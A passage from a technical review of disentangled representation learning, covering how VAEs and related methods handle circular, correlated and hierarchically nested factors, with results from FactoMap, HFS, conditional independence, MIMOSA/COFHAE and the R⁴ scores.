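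The calculation also assumes that every hue has the same total pixel brightness, but hues on the usual colour wheel differ. Pure yellow fully lights two of a screen's three colour channels, while pure red lights only one. Shifting the hue from red to yellow therefore adds light to the image, as does enlarging the object, so the two effects are not orthogonal.

### FactoMap and circular factors

Gupta and colleagues propose the Factor-Space Topographic Map (FactoMap), whose coordinates can follow such a geometry. It arranges 800 prototype images on a 40 by 20 lattice. Training matches each image with its nearest prototype, then makes that prototype and its lattice neighbours more like the image. The neighbourhood gradually shrinks during training. A new image's representation is the lattice position of its nearest prototype.

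The researcher chooses the lattice, and Gupta and colleagues compared a flat grid, a cylinder on which hue wraps around, and a cone on which the hue circle also widens as the object grows. They report that the cone gave the best disentanglement on 100,000 images that varied only in hue and size. The relevant test of the changing hue-to-size ratio is the cone against the cylinder, because both have a circular hue axis.

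The comparison with a β-VAE mainly tests the effect of using a coordinate that wraps round, as FactoMap does for hue, instead of an ordinary number, as a β-VAE does. FactoMap's hue coordinate provided 0.89 of the information about hue, compared with 0.67 for the most informative β-VAE latent. For size, the β-VAE did better, at 0.87 against 0.78. When Gupta and colleagues varied the β-VAE's main hue latent, the hue ran from green or cyan to red or magenta. The colours in between were either yellows and oranges or blues and purples, depending on the starting image, so most values of the latent corresponded to two different hues.

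A rough calculation gives the information lost to this ambiguity. Identifying one of ten equally common hues takes log₂ 10 = 3.32 bits. A latent that always leaves two hues equally likely misses one bit, so it provides 2.32 / 3.32 = 0.70 of the information. This is close to 0.67, although the exact share depends on how finely one divides the hues. A second β-VAE latent provided 0.58 and could help resolve the ambiguity. The β-VAE's InfoMEC modularity was still about 0.98, because using two latents for one factor does not reduce modularity.

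The failure on dSprites was more complete. Gupta and colleagues trained a β-VAE on all five varying factors, and it scored 0.82 for modularity and 0.88 for compactness. They then tested the same model on images in which only scale and orientation varied. Only one latent was active, and it encoded scale but not orientation. Compactness was undefined because its formula divides by zero when only one latent is active.

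These pairwise tests use few images, 240 for scale and orientation and 18 for scale and shape. Estimates of mutual information from such small samples are too high. In one case, a latent that was inactive on the full data set appeared to provide 0.96 of the information about scale. Gupta and colleagues therefore rely only on the general pattern.

FactoMap has so far been tested on at most two factors at once, and it requires users to specify in advance which factors are circular and how their effects vary. It also cannot represent non-orthogonal effects, such as those of hue and size on the usual colour wheel. Its results show that supplying the right geometry helps, but not that a method could discover that geometry from unlabelled images. For dSprites, Gupta and colleagues suspect that the different symmetries of squares, ellipses and hearts make orientation hard for a β-VAE to represent,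 but they did not test this directly.

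## What happens when the factors are correlated?

*On Disentangled Representations Learned from Correlated Data* (Träuble, Creager and colleagues, 2021) is a large study of how the standard methods cope with correlated factors. It introduces the problem with the example of height and foot length. Tall people tend to have long feet, so a collection of photographs would contain few tall people with small feet, and a model trained on it might use one latent for overall size instead of separate latents for height and foot length. A correlation can arise because one factor causes the other or because something else, such as age or sex, affects both. The full grids of dSprites and 3D Shapes contain no correlations, so the researchers had to add them.

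### Why an independent prior favours entanglement

A trained VAE generates new images by drawing each latent separately from its prior. If one latent encoded height and another foot length, the model would combine them as if they were unrelated. It would generate too many tall people with small feet and too few with long ones. Proposition 1 of Träuble and colleagues makes this precise. It assumes that the prior p(z) is a product of separate distributions, that the true distribution of factors p*(c) is not, and that some smooth, invertible function f* turns the factors into variables distributed according to the prior. The model can then match the true distribution of images only if its latents are entangled. The proof has five steps:

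1. A learned function f maps factors to latents. Drawing latents from the prior and undoing f gives a distribution over factors, p_θ(c), which the model has implicitly learned.
2. If the model is otherwise perfect, its error in the distribution of images equals its error in the distribution of factors: KL(p*(x) ‖ p_θ(x)) = KL(p*(c) ‖ p_θ(c)).
3. In a disentangled model, each latent depends on one factor. Undoing f one latent at a time turns independent latents into independent factors, so p_θ(c) is a product.
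4. The true distribution p*(c) is not a product, so the error is greater than zero.
5. An entangled model can use f* as its function, which makes the error exactly zero.

The equality in step 2 requires each image to come from only one combination of factors. This is not quite true of dSprites, where a square's orientation is ambiguous.

For example, let height h and foot length l follow Gaussian distributions with mean 0 and variance 1, and let their correlation be 0.8. The best that a disentangled model can do is to get the distribution of each factor right. Its remaining error is the total correlation of the factors, −½ log₂(1 − 0.8²) = 0.74 bits per image. An entangled model can avoid this error by using

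z₁ = (h + l)/√3.6 and z₂ = (h − l)/√0.4

The sum h + l has variance 1 + 1 + 2 × 0.8 = 3.6, the difference has variance 0.4, and the two are uncorrelated. The latents are therefore independent standard Gaussians, as the prior requires. The first latent measures overall size, and the second measures height relative to foot length.

Another solution that matches the prior is z₁ = h and z₂ = (l − 0.8h)/0.6. Here, changing the foot length affects only the second latent, but changing the height affects both. So although the proposition rules out perfect disentanglement, it does not determine how the factors mix or how badly.

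The impossibility theorem for independent factors shows only that entangled solutions fit the images as well as the disentangled one, so a helpful bias in the model can select the disentangled solution without worsening the fit. When the factors are correlated but the prior is independent, entangled solutions fit better, and the same bias has to overcome that advantage. The size of the advantage in practice has to be measured by experiment, because VAEs maximise only a lower bound on the likelihood and the way factors change the pixels also influences the latents.

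The disadvantage comes from the fixed prior. If the model could give its latents a correlation of 0.8, separate latents for height and foot length would fit perfectly. But so would entangled latents, so the ambiguity described by the impossibility theorem would return.

### Correlated versions of the benchmarks

Träuble and colleagues trained 4,260 models, 2,880 of them without supervision. These 2,880 covered the six methods from the study by Locatello and colleagues, with six penalty strengths and five random seeds for each. The training images came from five altered data sets, each with one correlated pair of factors. If both factors are rescaled to run from 0 to 1, the probability of a combination is

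p(c₁, c₂) ∝ exp(−(c₁ − c₂)² / (2σ²))

Low values of one correlated factor tend to go with low values of the other. A smaller σ makes the correlation stronger. The most mismatched combinations are 36% as common as matched ones at σ = 0.7, 4% at σ = 0.4, and 0.0004% at σ = 0.2. The remaining factors stay uniform and independent.

To measure entanglement, Träuble and colleagues computed the importance of each latent for each factor, as DCI does. They treated these importances as links between latents and factors, removed the weakest links first, and noted the threshold at which two factors no longer had any connection through shared latents. A high threshold means that the factors are hard to separate. The average scores were:

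| Correlated pair | σ = 0.2 | σ = 0.4 | σ = 0.7 | No correlation | Median of other pairs at σ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3D Shapes: size and azimuth | 0.38 | 0.26 | 0.13 | 0.08 | 0.09 |
| 3D Shapes: object colour and size | 0.29 | 0.28 | – | – | 0.07 |
| 3D Shapes: object colour and azimuth | 0.25 | 0.23 | – | – | 0.10 |
| dSprites: orientation and horizontal position | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.14 | 0.11 | 0.13 |
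| MPI3D: two arm joints | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.16 |

On 3D Shapes, the effect is large and confined to the correlated pair, size and azimuth (which the data set lists as orientation). In the model with the highest DCI score at σ = 0.2, one latent followed the main line of the correlation, along which size and azimuth change together, and another followed the smaller variation perpendicular to it. These two latents correspond to the sum and difference in the example of height and foot length.

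The evidence from the other two data sets is weaker because the models separated factors less well there even without correlations, which leaves less room for a difference. In dSprites, the correlation is also partly invisible because a square looks the same after every quarter turn. At σ = 0.2, the orientations at a given position have a standard deviation of about 72 degrees, so squares near the middle of the picture show every visible rotation about equally often.

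The methods that penalise total correlation were the most sensitive to correlation between the factors. For size and azimuth, FactorVAE's score rose from 0.03 without correlation to 0.48 at σ = 0.2, and β-TCVAE's rose from 0.05 to 0.41. AnnealedVAE, which has no such penalty, rose less, from 0.11 to 0.32. This fits the earlier point that penalising total correlation discourages a model from using separate latents for correlated factors.

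#### What the overall scores miss

Träuble and colleagues found no clear trend in the usual disentanglement scores as the correlation became stronger, whether they computed the scores on correlated or uncorrelated images. One reason is that the scores average over all the factors, and only one of the 15 pairs of factors in 3D Shapes was correlated. When they restricted the scores to the two correlated factors, DCI reflected the entanglement, but the other scores showed little or no trend.

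The entanglement can matter when a prediction should not depend on a sensitive attribute. For example, a latent that mixes foot length and height is a poor basis for a decision that may take only foot length into account. Träuble and colleagues measured unfairness as how much predictions of one factor in the correlated pair varied with the other, and found that it increased with the strength of the correlation. Earlier work had found some unfairness even with independent factors.

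#### Combinations outside the training data

Models with entangled latents could still handle unfamiliar combinations of factors. Träuble and colleagues took the 3D Shapes model with the highest DCI score and gave it images with sizes and azimuths that practically never occurred together in training, and it reconstructed them correctly. In a plot of the two entangled latents, the familiar combinations formed part of a slanted grid, and the new ones extended it. This is possible because a sum and a difference of the two factors remain meaningful for values outside the training range. However, changing either latent still changed both size and azimuth, so the model could reproduce new combinations but could not control the two factors separately.

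The evidence is limited to visual inspection of a few selected models. Four others, trained with correlations that involved object colour, produced similar plots.

### Correcting the latents with labels or image pairs

If a model has learned the sum and difference of two factors, a linear formula can recover the factors. Träuble and colleagues used a few labelled images to find the two latents involved, fitted a linear regression from these latents to the two factors, and replaced the latents with the regression's predictions. With 100 labels, equal to about 0.02% of the images in 3D Shapes, the entanglement score for size and azimuth fell from 0.38 to 0.17 at σ = 0.2 and from 0.26 to 0.10 at σ = 0.4. At σ = 0.2, using 10,000 labels lowered the score only to 0.15, still above the 0.07 of the other pairs.

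Linear regression can fail if the correlation is spread over more than two latents, or if a factor has no natural order. For object colour, the researchers instead used a small neural network and 1,000 labels. The score for colour and size fell from 0.30 to 0.16, but the score for colour and azimuth fell only from 0.25 to 0.20. The labelled images came from a distribution in which the factors were uniform and independent. Collecting such a sample for height and foot length would require finding as many tall people with short feet as tall people with long feet.

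The other remedy is weak supervision from pairs of images, with a method Locatello and colleagues published in 2020. In the version tested, the two images differed in exactly one factor, but the pairs were not labelled with which one. The method compares the two encodings, estimates which latents have changed, and averages the others across the pair before reconstructing both images. If the changed factor affects several latents, averaging some of them worsens the reconstruction.

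Träuble and colleagues trained 360 such models on the three correlated versions of 3D Shapes. Many reached a perfect DCI score, whatever the strength of the correlation. The pairs preserved the correlation. If the changed factor was size, for instance, its new value came from the distribution of sizes at that azimuth and was usually close to the old one. The remaining 1,020 models used pairs in which the researchers changed factors more freely, under different assumptions about the cause of the correlation, and gave similar results.

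This is strong evidence that small, controlled changes can identify factors that rarely vary separately. But pairs that differ by such changes are hard to obtain for people, and Träuble and colleagues acknowledge that it may be impossible to vary attributes such as sex or race in this way.

### Independence once a factor is known

Labelling every image does not solve the problem if training still requires the latents to be independent. Funke, Vicol and colleagues (2021), in *Disentanglement and Generalization Under Correlation Shifts*, prove that if two factors share information but their latents share none, at least one latent must lack some information about its factor. For example, height and foot length are correlated, so two latents that encode them perfectly must also share information.

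Funke and colleagues instead require the latents to be independent once either factor is known:

I(z₁; z₂ | s₁) = 0 and I(z₁; z₂ | s₂) = 0

Here s₁ and s₂ are the factors, and z₁ and z₂ are their latents. Each expression is a conditional mutual information, which measures the information the latents share among images with the same value of the given factor. Suppose z₁ encodes height and z₂ encodes foot length. Among people of the same height, z₁ should provide no further information about z₂. Across the whole population, the two latents may remain correlated, as height and foot length are.

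They tested the idea on a problem that they could solve exactly. Two Gaussian factors had a correlation of 0.8, and the model received a noisy measurement of each. The paper gives the variance of the noise as 0.01, but the results match a variance of 0.1. The table shows how much of the variance in the factors each solution explained:

| Objective | Same correlation as in training | No correlation |
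|---|---|---|
| Prediction error only | 91.9% | 87.6% |
| Prediction error, with independent latents | 69.8% | 65.0% |
| Prediction error, with conditionally independent latents | 90.9% | 90.9% |

The first solution estimates each factor by adding 0.81 times its own measurement and 0.14 times the other one. If a measurement of foot length is noisy, height provides extra evidence, but this adjustment introduces errors when the two are no longer related. Conditional independence removes the adjustment, which makes predictions one percentage point worse while the correlation lasts and 3.3 points better when it disappears. Requiring fully independent latents makes predictions much worse in both cases.

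For images, Funke and colleagues trained an encoder against a second network, much as in FactorVAE. They selected images that shared the value of one attribute and shuffled the other latents among them. The second network learned to tell the shuffled encodings from the real ones, while the encoder learned to make them indistinguishable. In one test, the images showed two partly hidden handwritten digits, each a 3 or an 8, that usually matched during training. When this correlation changed, accuracy stayed much steadier under the conditional method than under the alternatives.

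Another test used CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs with labelled attributes. Funke and colleagues selected photographs so that most men smiled and most women did not. At a correlation of 0.8, an ordinary classifier misclassified 49% of the rare unsmiling men, compared with 25% for the conditional method.

The method requires attribute labels for some of the images, and the shuffling works only for attributes with discrete values. Someone must also decide in advance which correlations the model should ignore.

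Almudévar and Ortega, whose minimality score appeared earlier, prove that a latent with the highest possible minimality meets a closely related condition.

### When is it right to encode a correlation?

The results of Funke and colleagues also support using correlations. As long as tall people have long feet, a model that uses height will estimate foot length more accurately from a blurred photograph. A model that generates people should also produce realistic proportions. A single latent for size can be a sensible summary if the aim is to describe the training data. In 2016, Higgins and colleagues similarly counted one latent for each pair of linked arms on their amoeba as a success.

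Träuble and colleagues give three reasons for separating the factors even when they are correlated. A representation should remain useful for people of a different age or sex, among whom the correlation may differ. It should let someone change one factor without changing the others. And someone making a decision may have to disregard a sensitive attribute even if it helps with prediction.

A model can generate realistic people and still change foot length alone if it keeps separate latents for height and foot length and represents their positive correlation elsewhere, for instance in a prior that allows dependence. The standard VAE cannot do this because its prior treats the latents as independent, so it can only represent the correlation in the mapping between latents and images.

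When the input is noisy, an estimate must either use the correlation between factors or ignore it. The better choice depends on whether the correlation will persist, which cannot be determined from the training images alone. For example, it could be reasonable to use a correlation in a height chart for one population but ignore it in a system for use in many countries.

### Requiring every combination to be possible

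Wang and Jordan (2021), in *Desiderata for Representation Learning*, replace independence with complete support, the weaker assumption introduced earlier. They derive it from a causal definition of disentanglement, in which the factors do not affect one another but may have a common cause. They assume that no value of this common cause rules out any value of a factor. The support of a disentangled representation must then satisfy

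supp(z₁, …, z_d) = supp(z₁) × … × supp(z_d)

The product on the right contains every combination of the values that the latents take individually. For two latents with bounded, continuous ranges, it is a rectangle. Correlation changes how densely the points fill the rectangle but not its outline. Wang and Jordan illustrate this with a subset of dSprites in which shape, scale and orientation are correlated but every combination still occurs.

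The assumption about the common cause can fail in ordinary data. In photographs that include babies, age affects both height and foot length, and no baby is two metres tall. Wang and Jordan mention rabbits, which would not appear against a background of open sea. In such cases, some combinations of factor values do not occur, so the true factors do not have complete support.

The independent-support condition can expose some entangled representations. Suppose that height and foot length each run from 0 to 1 and that every combination occurs. If their sum is 2, both must be 1, so their difference must be 0. Some combinations of sum and difference therefore can't occur, and a representation that encodes these two quantities fails the test. But the entangled alternatives in the impossibility theorem map the support onto itself, so they pass. Any theorem about when independent support identifies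 a representation, including Wang and Jordan's, needs further conditions to exclude these alternatives.

#### A penalty on missing combinations

Roth, Ibrahim and colleagues (2022), in *Disentanglement of Correlated Factors via Hausdorff Factorized Support*, arrived at the same condition independently and turned it into a training objective, known as HFS. For each pair of latents, HFS does the following:

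1. Encode a batch of images and list the values of the two latents.
2. Form every combination of a value of the first latent with a value of the second.
3. For each combination, find the distance to the nearest encoded image.
4. Use the largest of these distances as the penalty.

The total penalty is the sum over all pairs. Suppose a batch contains three images, encoded as (0, 0), (0.5, 0.5) and (1, 1). The combination (0, 1) is 0.71 from its nearest image, so the penalty is 0.71. Adding one image at (0, 1) and one at (1, 0) lowers the penalty to 0.5. Adding a thousand copies of the original three images would not change it. The penalty therefore depends on which combinations occur in the batch, not on how often they occur.

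Wang and Jordan use a similar distance to score representations, but they consider all the latents at once. Roth and colleagues consider only pairs of latents, because even a large data set cannot contain every combination of many factors. They add the penalty to a reconstruction loss because the encoder could otherwise reduce the penalty to zero by giving every image the same code.

Their study included more than 20,000 models. They used the same sampling formula as Träuble and colleagues, with up to three correlated pairs, and also tried a setting in which one factor was correlated with all the others. Most of the correlations were stronger, with σ = 0.1 for the pairs and σ = 0.2 for the shared factor. The median DCI disentanglement scores on uncorrelated test images from 3D Shapes, out of 100, were:

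| Method | No correlation | One pair | Two pairs | Three pairs | Shared factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| β-VAE | 70.7 | 71.6 | 55.6 | 37.1 | 38.0 |
| HFS alone | 78.3 | 77.8 | 56.0 | 47.5 | 46.2 |
| β-VAE with HFS | 91.2 | 80.9 | 67.6 | 47.9 | 63.5 |
| β-TCVAE | 77.1 | 71.1 | 63.8 | 47.3 | 49.9 |
| β-TCVAE with HFS | 85.7 | 75.2 | 68.3 | 51.6 | 61.5 |

The β-VAE's score did not fall when only one pair of factors was correlated, which agrees with Träuble and colleagues' finding that an overall score can miss a single entangled pair. With three correlated pairs, it fell by almost half. On dSprites, one correlated pair lowered the score from 32.2 to 9.5, a much clearer effect than Träuble and colleagues found there with a weaker correlation and a different measure.

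Adding HFS to the β-VAE raised the median score in every setting that Roth and colleagues tested on 3D Shapes, dSprites and MPI3D. On 3D Shapes, the gain was 25.5 points with a shared factor, 20.5 with no correlation, and only 9.3 with one correlated pair. HFS is therefore a useful penalty in general, but these results do not show that its benefit comes mainly from tolerating correlation. Strong correlations still lowered the scores of every version.

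One possible reason is that the factors had complete support in theory but not within a batch. At σ = 0.1, two values half a range apart occur together about 270,000 times less often than matching values, so the factor values in a batch would fill a narrow diagonal band instead of a square. The sum and difference of the factors fill a rectangle better than the factors do, so the penalty could favour the entangled solution. Roth and colleagues acknowledge that their method still relies on the helpful biases of autoencoders.

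Using HFS with a β-VAE also increased the accuracy of classifiers that predicted the factors from its representations, especially when few labels were available. In the uncorrelated setting, the relative improvement rose from 4% to 45% as the number of labels fell. The gain also tended to be larger when the correlations in the training and test images differed more. The HFS penalty can also help with choosing a model, because it needs no labels and lower values tended to accompany better disentanglement. This relationship was less reliable when the training correlations were strong.

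*GenAI Powered Dynamic Causal Inference with Unstructured Data* (2026) uses complete support outside image benchmarks, to separate a feature whose effect a researcher wants to estimate from confounding features in the same data. Its proof requires every combination of the two to be possible, so that either can change without the other. The 2025 results of Matthes and colleagues, described earlier, do not require even complete support.

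### Range instead of independence

*Range, not Independence, Drives Modularity in Biologically Inspired Representations* (Dorrell, Hsu and colleagues, 2024) shows that some combinations of factor values matter more than others in networks whose units, like biological neurons, cannot have negative activity and should use as little energy as possible.

Suppose two uncorrelated factors each run from −1 to 1. A unit that encodes one factor needs a constant of 1 added to keep its activity nonnegative. A unit that encodes their sum needs a constant of 2 if both factors can be at their minimum together. The energy penalty grows with the square of the constant, so two separate units have a total penalty of 1² + 1² = 2, while the mixed unit has a penalty of 2² = 4. (The other penalties are equal in this simple case.) If the factors are never at their minimum together and their sum never falls below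 −1.2, the mixed unit's penalty is only 1.2² = 1.44, so mixing uses less energy than separate units.

For linear networks that reconstruct their input perfectly, Dorrell and colleagues prove exactly when the optimal solution is modular, meaning no unit mixes factors. The condition depends on the shape of the support at its extremes and on the correlations between pairs of factors. If every combination of extreme factor values occurs, however rarely, the optimal solution is modular. In one experiment, removing a single data point from a corner of the support changed the optimal solution from modular to mixed.

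They then tested the same idea on nonlinear networks, where the proof does not apply. One network identified which region of a picture contained a lit pixel and where in that region it was. Another reconstructed the values of several factors. A third, which restricts each latent to a small set of values, was trained on Isaac3D, a dataset of realistic synthetic images. In all three tests, removing corner combinations mixed the factors much more than adding a correlation that left the corners in place, even when the overall statistical dependence was the same. Removing combinations from the middle also mixed the factors less than removing corners did.

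The theory may explain two conflicting recordings of grid cells, neurons that fire at regularly spaced positions as an animal moves. In one experiment, the cells still represented only position after researchers introduced rewards, while in the other their firing patterns shifted towards the rewards. Reward and position were correlated in both, but only the first experiment allowed every combination of the two. Dorrell and colleagues reproduced the difference in a simulated network, which represented position and reward in separate units until every room had its rewards in the same fixed places.

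Their simulations also show how an incomplete list of factors can make a network's units look entangled when they are not. One network tracked three objects with correlated positions, and each unit encoded only one object. To someone who knew about only two of the objects, the units for the third would appear to mix the other two. Similarly, a latent that encodes an unlabelled factor can look entangled if that factor is correlated with several labelled ones.

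None of these tests used a VAE, so it would be premature to apply the result directly to VAEs. Experiments by Träuble and colleagues suggest that VAEs are less tolerant of correlation. At σ = 0.4, mismatched extremes were still 4% as common as matching ones, but the entanglement score for size and azimuth was 0.26, compared with 0.08 without correlation. An independent prior penalises any dependence, even if it leaves the range intact.

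Perfect reconstruction also gives rare images unusual influence, because the network must encode even the rarest one. When Dorrell and colleagues allowed reconstruction errors in exchange for lower energy use, the best solution ignored very improbable combinations. For such a network, an extremely rare combination has much the same effect as a missing one.

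## What happens when some factors exist only for certain values of others?

Some combinations of factors are missing from a data set because they are impossible, and collecting more images will never supply them. Suppose that 10% of the images in a collection show dogs and 40% show animals, counting the dogs. If the two properties were independent, 0.10 × 0.60 = 6% of the images would show dogs that are not animals. None do, because being a dog entails being an animal:

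| | Animal | Not an animal |
|---|---|---|
| Dog | 10% (4% if independent) | 0% (6% if independent) |
| Not a dog | 30% (36% if independent) | 60% (54% if independent) |

Independence fails here, and so does the weaker assumption that every combination is possible, on which factorised-support methods such as HFS rely.

The correlation coefficient between "dog" and "animal" is only 0.41, about half the 0.8 for height and foot length, but this dependence is much harder to remove. A researcher can make height and foot length independent by giving more weight to the rarer combinations, but this doesn't work for "dog" and "animal". The share of dogs among non-animals is always zero, so independence would require it to be zero among animals too. The researcher would have to discard either all the dogs or all the images without animals, which would make one of the two properties constant.

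A related problem is nesting, where a factor exists only when another factor takes a certain value. A drawing of a moon has a phase, for example, but a drawing of a star does not. A data set could give every star a phase of zero, but then only moons would have other phases, and many combinations would be missing. If moons, stars and spaceships were equally common, the phase label would also reveal whether the image shows a moon, which is 0.92 bits of information. Alternatively, the program could pick a phase for every star and never draw it. The labels would then be independent and every combination would occur, but no model could recover a star's phase from its image, just as no model can tell how many quarter turns a dSprites square has made.

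The remaining option is to leave the phase of a star undefined and let different images use different latents. This also handles entailment. If a representation records "dog or not" only when it has already recorded an animal, it cannot represent a dog that is not an animal. A quarter of the animals are dogs, and "dog or not" can vary freely among the animals.

*Unsupervised Disentanglement Without Compromises* excludes such cases by definition. It compares factors to sliders that one can set in any combination, and calls this freedom "precisely what gives meaning to the notion of separate factors". By that standard, "dog" and "animal" are not separate factors. The definition is consistent, but a theory built on it cannot cover taxonomies.

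### Spaceshapes and Chopsticks

*Benchmarks, Algorithms, and Metrics for Hierarchical Disentanglement* (Ross and Doshi-Velez, 2021) presents test data, a training method and scores for nested factors. Its motivating example is diabetes, which has several types and subtypes. Some differences between patients probably exist only within one subtype, so a faithful representation would have latents that apply only to patients with that subtype.

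Ross and Doshi-Velez arrange the factors in a tree. Each node holds a group of continuous factors and at most one categorical factor, whose value determines which group comes next. Each image corresponds to one path down from the root, and only the factors on that path are active. They compare this to a user interface in which choosing a radio button reveals more sliders.

Spaceshapes is their extension of dSprites. Its images are also black and white and 64 pixels wide and high, and each shows a moon, a star or a ship. Every shape has a horizontal and a vertical position, but the other factors depend on the branch:

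| Branch | Continuous factors | Numbers needed |
|---|---|---|
| Moon | two positions, phase | 3 |
| Star | two positions, sharpness of its shine | 3 |
| Ship without a jet | two positions, angle | 3 |
| Ship with a jet | two positions, angle, jet length | 4 |

In Spaceshapes, the number of values needed to describe an image depends on what the image shows, unlike in dSprites, where it is the same for every image. The program that generates Spaceshapes also samples the continuous factors from uniform distributions instead of using a grid of fixed values.

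Spaceshapes has only two levels of branching, so Ross and Doshi-Velez also made Chopsticks, a family of data sets that can branch to any depth. Each item is a sequence of 64 numbers that starts out as a straight line. Depending on the version, the line has a random slope, a random intercept (its height at the start), both, or one of the two chosen at random. The program then randomly either leaves the line alone or chops it, adding another random slope, intercept, or both to the right half. It may then chop that half again. In the version with both, it takes two numbers to describe an unchopped line, four for a line chopped once, and six for a line chopped twice.

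Ross and Doshi-Velez intended the process to be equally likely to stop at each level, but the formula in their appendix doesn't quite achieve this. With at most two chops, 25% of the lines stay whole, 37.5% are chopped once, and 37.5% are chopped twice. This hardly matters for the experiments, since every level still has plenty of examples.

### How MIMOSA infers the hierarchy

All the moon images together form a three-dimensional surface, or manifold, in the space of possible images, because three numbers are enough to locate any of them. Ships with jets form a four-dimensional one. MIMOSA (Multi-manifold IsoMap On Smooth Autoencoder) looks for these surfaces in unlabelled data and infers the tree from how they fit together:

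1. Train an ordinary autoencoder to compress each item to a short vector. For Spaceshapes, this reduces 4,096 pixels to seven numbers. The network must use smooth activation functions, because functions with a kink put sharp corners in the surfaces.
2. Take the 40 nearest neighbours of each point and find the main directions in which they spread. The number of directions needed to account for nearly all the spread is the local dimension.
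3. Join neighbouring points into a component if their directions are nearly parallel.
4. Merge components of the same dimension if their edges line up, and discard small leftover pieces.
5. Link each component to any higher-dimensional component that encloses it, meaning that its points all lie close to points of the larger one.
6. Convert these links into a tree of factors and assign each remaining data point to a branch.

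The method compares directions, unlike clustering, which groups points by distance alone. Where two surfaces cross, points from both can be very close together, and only their directions show which surface each belongs to.

The enclosure step is easiest to see in Chopsticks. An unchopped line is the same as a chopped line whose right half has an added slope and intercept of zero, so the unchopped lines form a lower-dimensional surface inside the space of chopped lines. On this basis, MIMOSA assigns chopped lines all the factors of unchopped lines, plus some of their own.

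### How COFHAE trains on it

COFHAE (COnditionally Factorized Hierarchical AutoEncoder) trains a new autoencoder to match the tree from MIMOSA. The encoder outputs a number for every continuous factor in the tree and a score for every option of every categorical factor. The scores select a path, and a mask reduces the latents off that path towards zero. The decoder reconstructs the item from the remaining latents. Training penalises reconstruction errors, disagreement with the branch MIMOSA assigned, and dependence between active latents.

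The penalty on dependence modifies FactorVAE's, which trains a second network to recognise shuffled vectors. On Spaceshapes, the original version would penalise even a perfect representation. If the three shapes are equally common, a ninth of the shuffled vectors have both a phase and a shine, although no image has both, so the second network can easily recognise them. The phase, shine and angle latents have a total correlation of 1.17 bits, entirely because exactly one of them is active at a time. An encoder could lower this penalty only by moving away from the true factors.

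COFHAE shuffles a latent only among the items in which it is active. One moon can receive another moon's phase, while stars and ships keep a phase value of zero. A perfect representation of Spaceshapes then has the same distribution before and after shuffling, so the penalty is zero.

COFHAE still assumes that continuous factors are independent once the categories are known. Ross and Doshi-Velez call this a major assumption, though weaker than assuming independence across the whole data set. For instance, if large ships tended to point upwards, COFHAE would have the same difficulty that ordinary methods have with height and foot length.

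### The R⁴ scores

Ross and Doshi-Velez also needed a score that does not assume independent factors. Their R⁴, short for "right-representation R²", tests whether some latent can be converted into each factor and back again. For each pair of a factor vᵢ and a latent zⱼ, they train one model to predict the latent from the factor and another to predict the factor from the latent. With K factors, the score is

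R⁴ = (1/K) Σᵢ maxⱼ √[R²(vᵢ → zⱼ) × R²(zⱼ → vᵢ)]

Here R² measures predictions on new data, and negative values count as zero. Both directions are necessary. If a factor v is uniform between −1 and 1 and a latent equals v², the factor predicts the latent perfectly. But the latent does not determine the sign of v, so the best prediction of v is always 0. R² in that direction is therefore 0, and so is the product. For categorical factors, accuracy replaces R².

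R⁴ uses only the best latent for each factor, so it doesn't penalise other latents for being informative too. MIG subtracts the second-best latent's mutual information with the factor, so it penalises entailment in the same way as correlation. If one latent copies "dog" and another copies "animal" without errors, each carries 0.14 bits about the other property. The normalised gap is 0.69 for "dog" and 0.85 for "animal", so this perfect representation gets a MIG of 0.77 and an R⁴ of 1.

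Nested factors raise a further difficulty, since a score needs to do something with the phase of a star. Filling in zeros can inflate R⁴, because a factor and a latent then agree on every image in which neither is active. The conditional version, R⁴c, compares them only on images where both are active. It also accepts two rearrangements of the tree that Ross and Doshi-Velez consider equivalent to the original:

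- Merging up replaces phase, shine and angle with a single latent whose effect depends on the shape.
- Pushing down gives each shape its own pair of position latents instead of one shared pair.

These allowances raise the scores considerably. In one β-TCVAE trained on Spaceshapes, a single latent tracked both the phase of moons and the shine of stars, and the model scored 0.47 on R⁴ and 0.69 on R⁴c. One COFHAE model that had learned separate positions for each shape scored 0.79 on R⁴ and 0.89 on R⁴c. A person using the representation might well prefer a latent that always means the same thing. Ross and Doshi-Velez left it to later work to determine which arrangement is most natural.

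One test applied the scores to a model whose encoder had learned directly from the true factor values, so any sound score should have been close to 1. On the two data sets compared, only R⁴ and R⁴c were consistently near 1. DCI disentanglement came close, but MIG, SAP and the FactorVAE score were not reliably high. The usual scores can therefore be low for a correct representation when factors are nested, so a low MIG on hierarchical data is weak evidence against a model.

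### Results on nine data sets

The experiments used Spaceshapes and eight versions of Chopsticks, four with at most one chop and four with at most two. Three measures describe how well MIMOSA recovered the structure. Purity is the share of points in each learned branch that belong to the same true branch. Coverage is the share of the training data that MIMOSA did not discard. Tree errors are the number of insertions, deletions or changes needed to correct the learned tree, not counting merging up or pushing down. The averages over five runs were:

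| Data set | Purity | Coverage | Tree errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spaceshapes | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
| One chop: intercept | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0 |
| One chop: slope | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0 |
| One chop: both | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0 |
| One chop: either | 1.00 | 0.94 | 0 |
| Two chops: intercept | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0 |
| Two chops: slope | 0.95 | 0.98 | 0 |
| Two chops: both | 0.94 | 0.82 | 0 |
| Two chops: either | 0.93 | 0.75 | 2.4 |

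MIMOSA found the right tree every time on eight of the nine datasets. On the ninth, it generally found 12 of the 14 branches, and it discarded a quarter of the data.

Ross and Doshi-Velez compared COFHAE with six flat methods (those without a tree): an ordinary autoencoder, a VAE, β-TCVAE, FactorVAE, JointVAE and CascadeVAE. JointVAE and CascadeVAE combine continuous and categorical latents, and the researchers gave them the true structure of the categories. COFHAE had the highest R⁴c on all nine datasets, both on average and in its best run, and was nearly perfect on six. It scored lower on Spaceshapes and on the two-chop versions with "both" and "either". The flat methods' representations were mostly much more entangled, though JointVAE, β-TCVAE and CascadeVAE were sometimes competitive.

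Stronger disentanglement penalties often lowered the flat methods' scores. JointVAE, the closest competitor, did best at the lowest setting tested, where it is equivalent to a normal VAE. One would expect this if the penalty on total correlation makes models less likely to learn nested factors.

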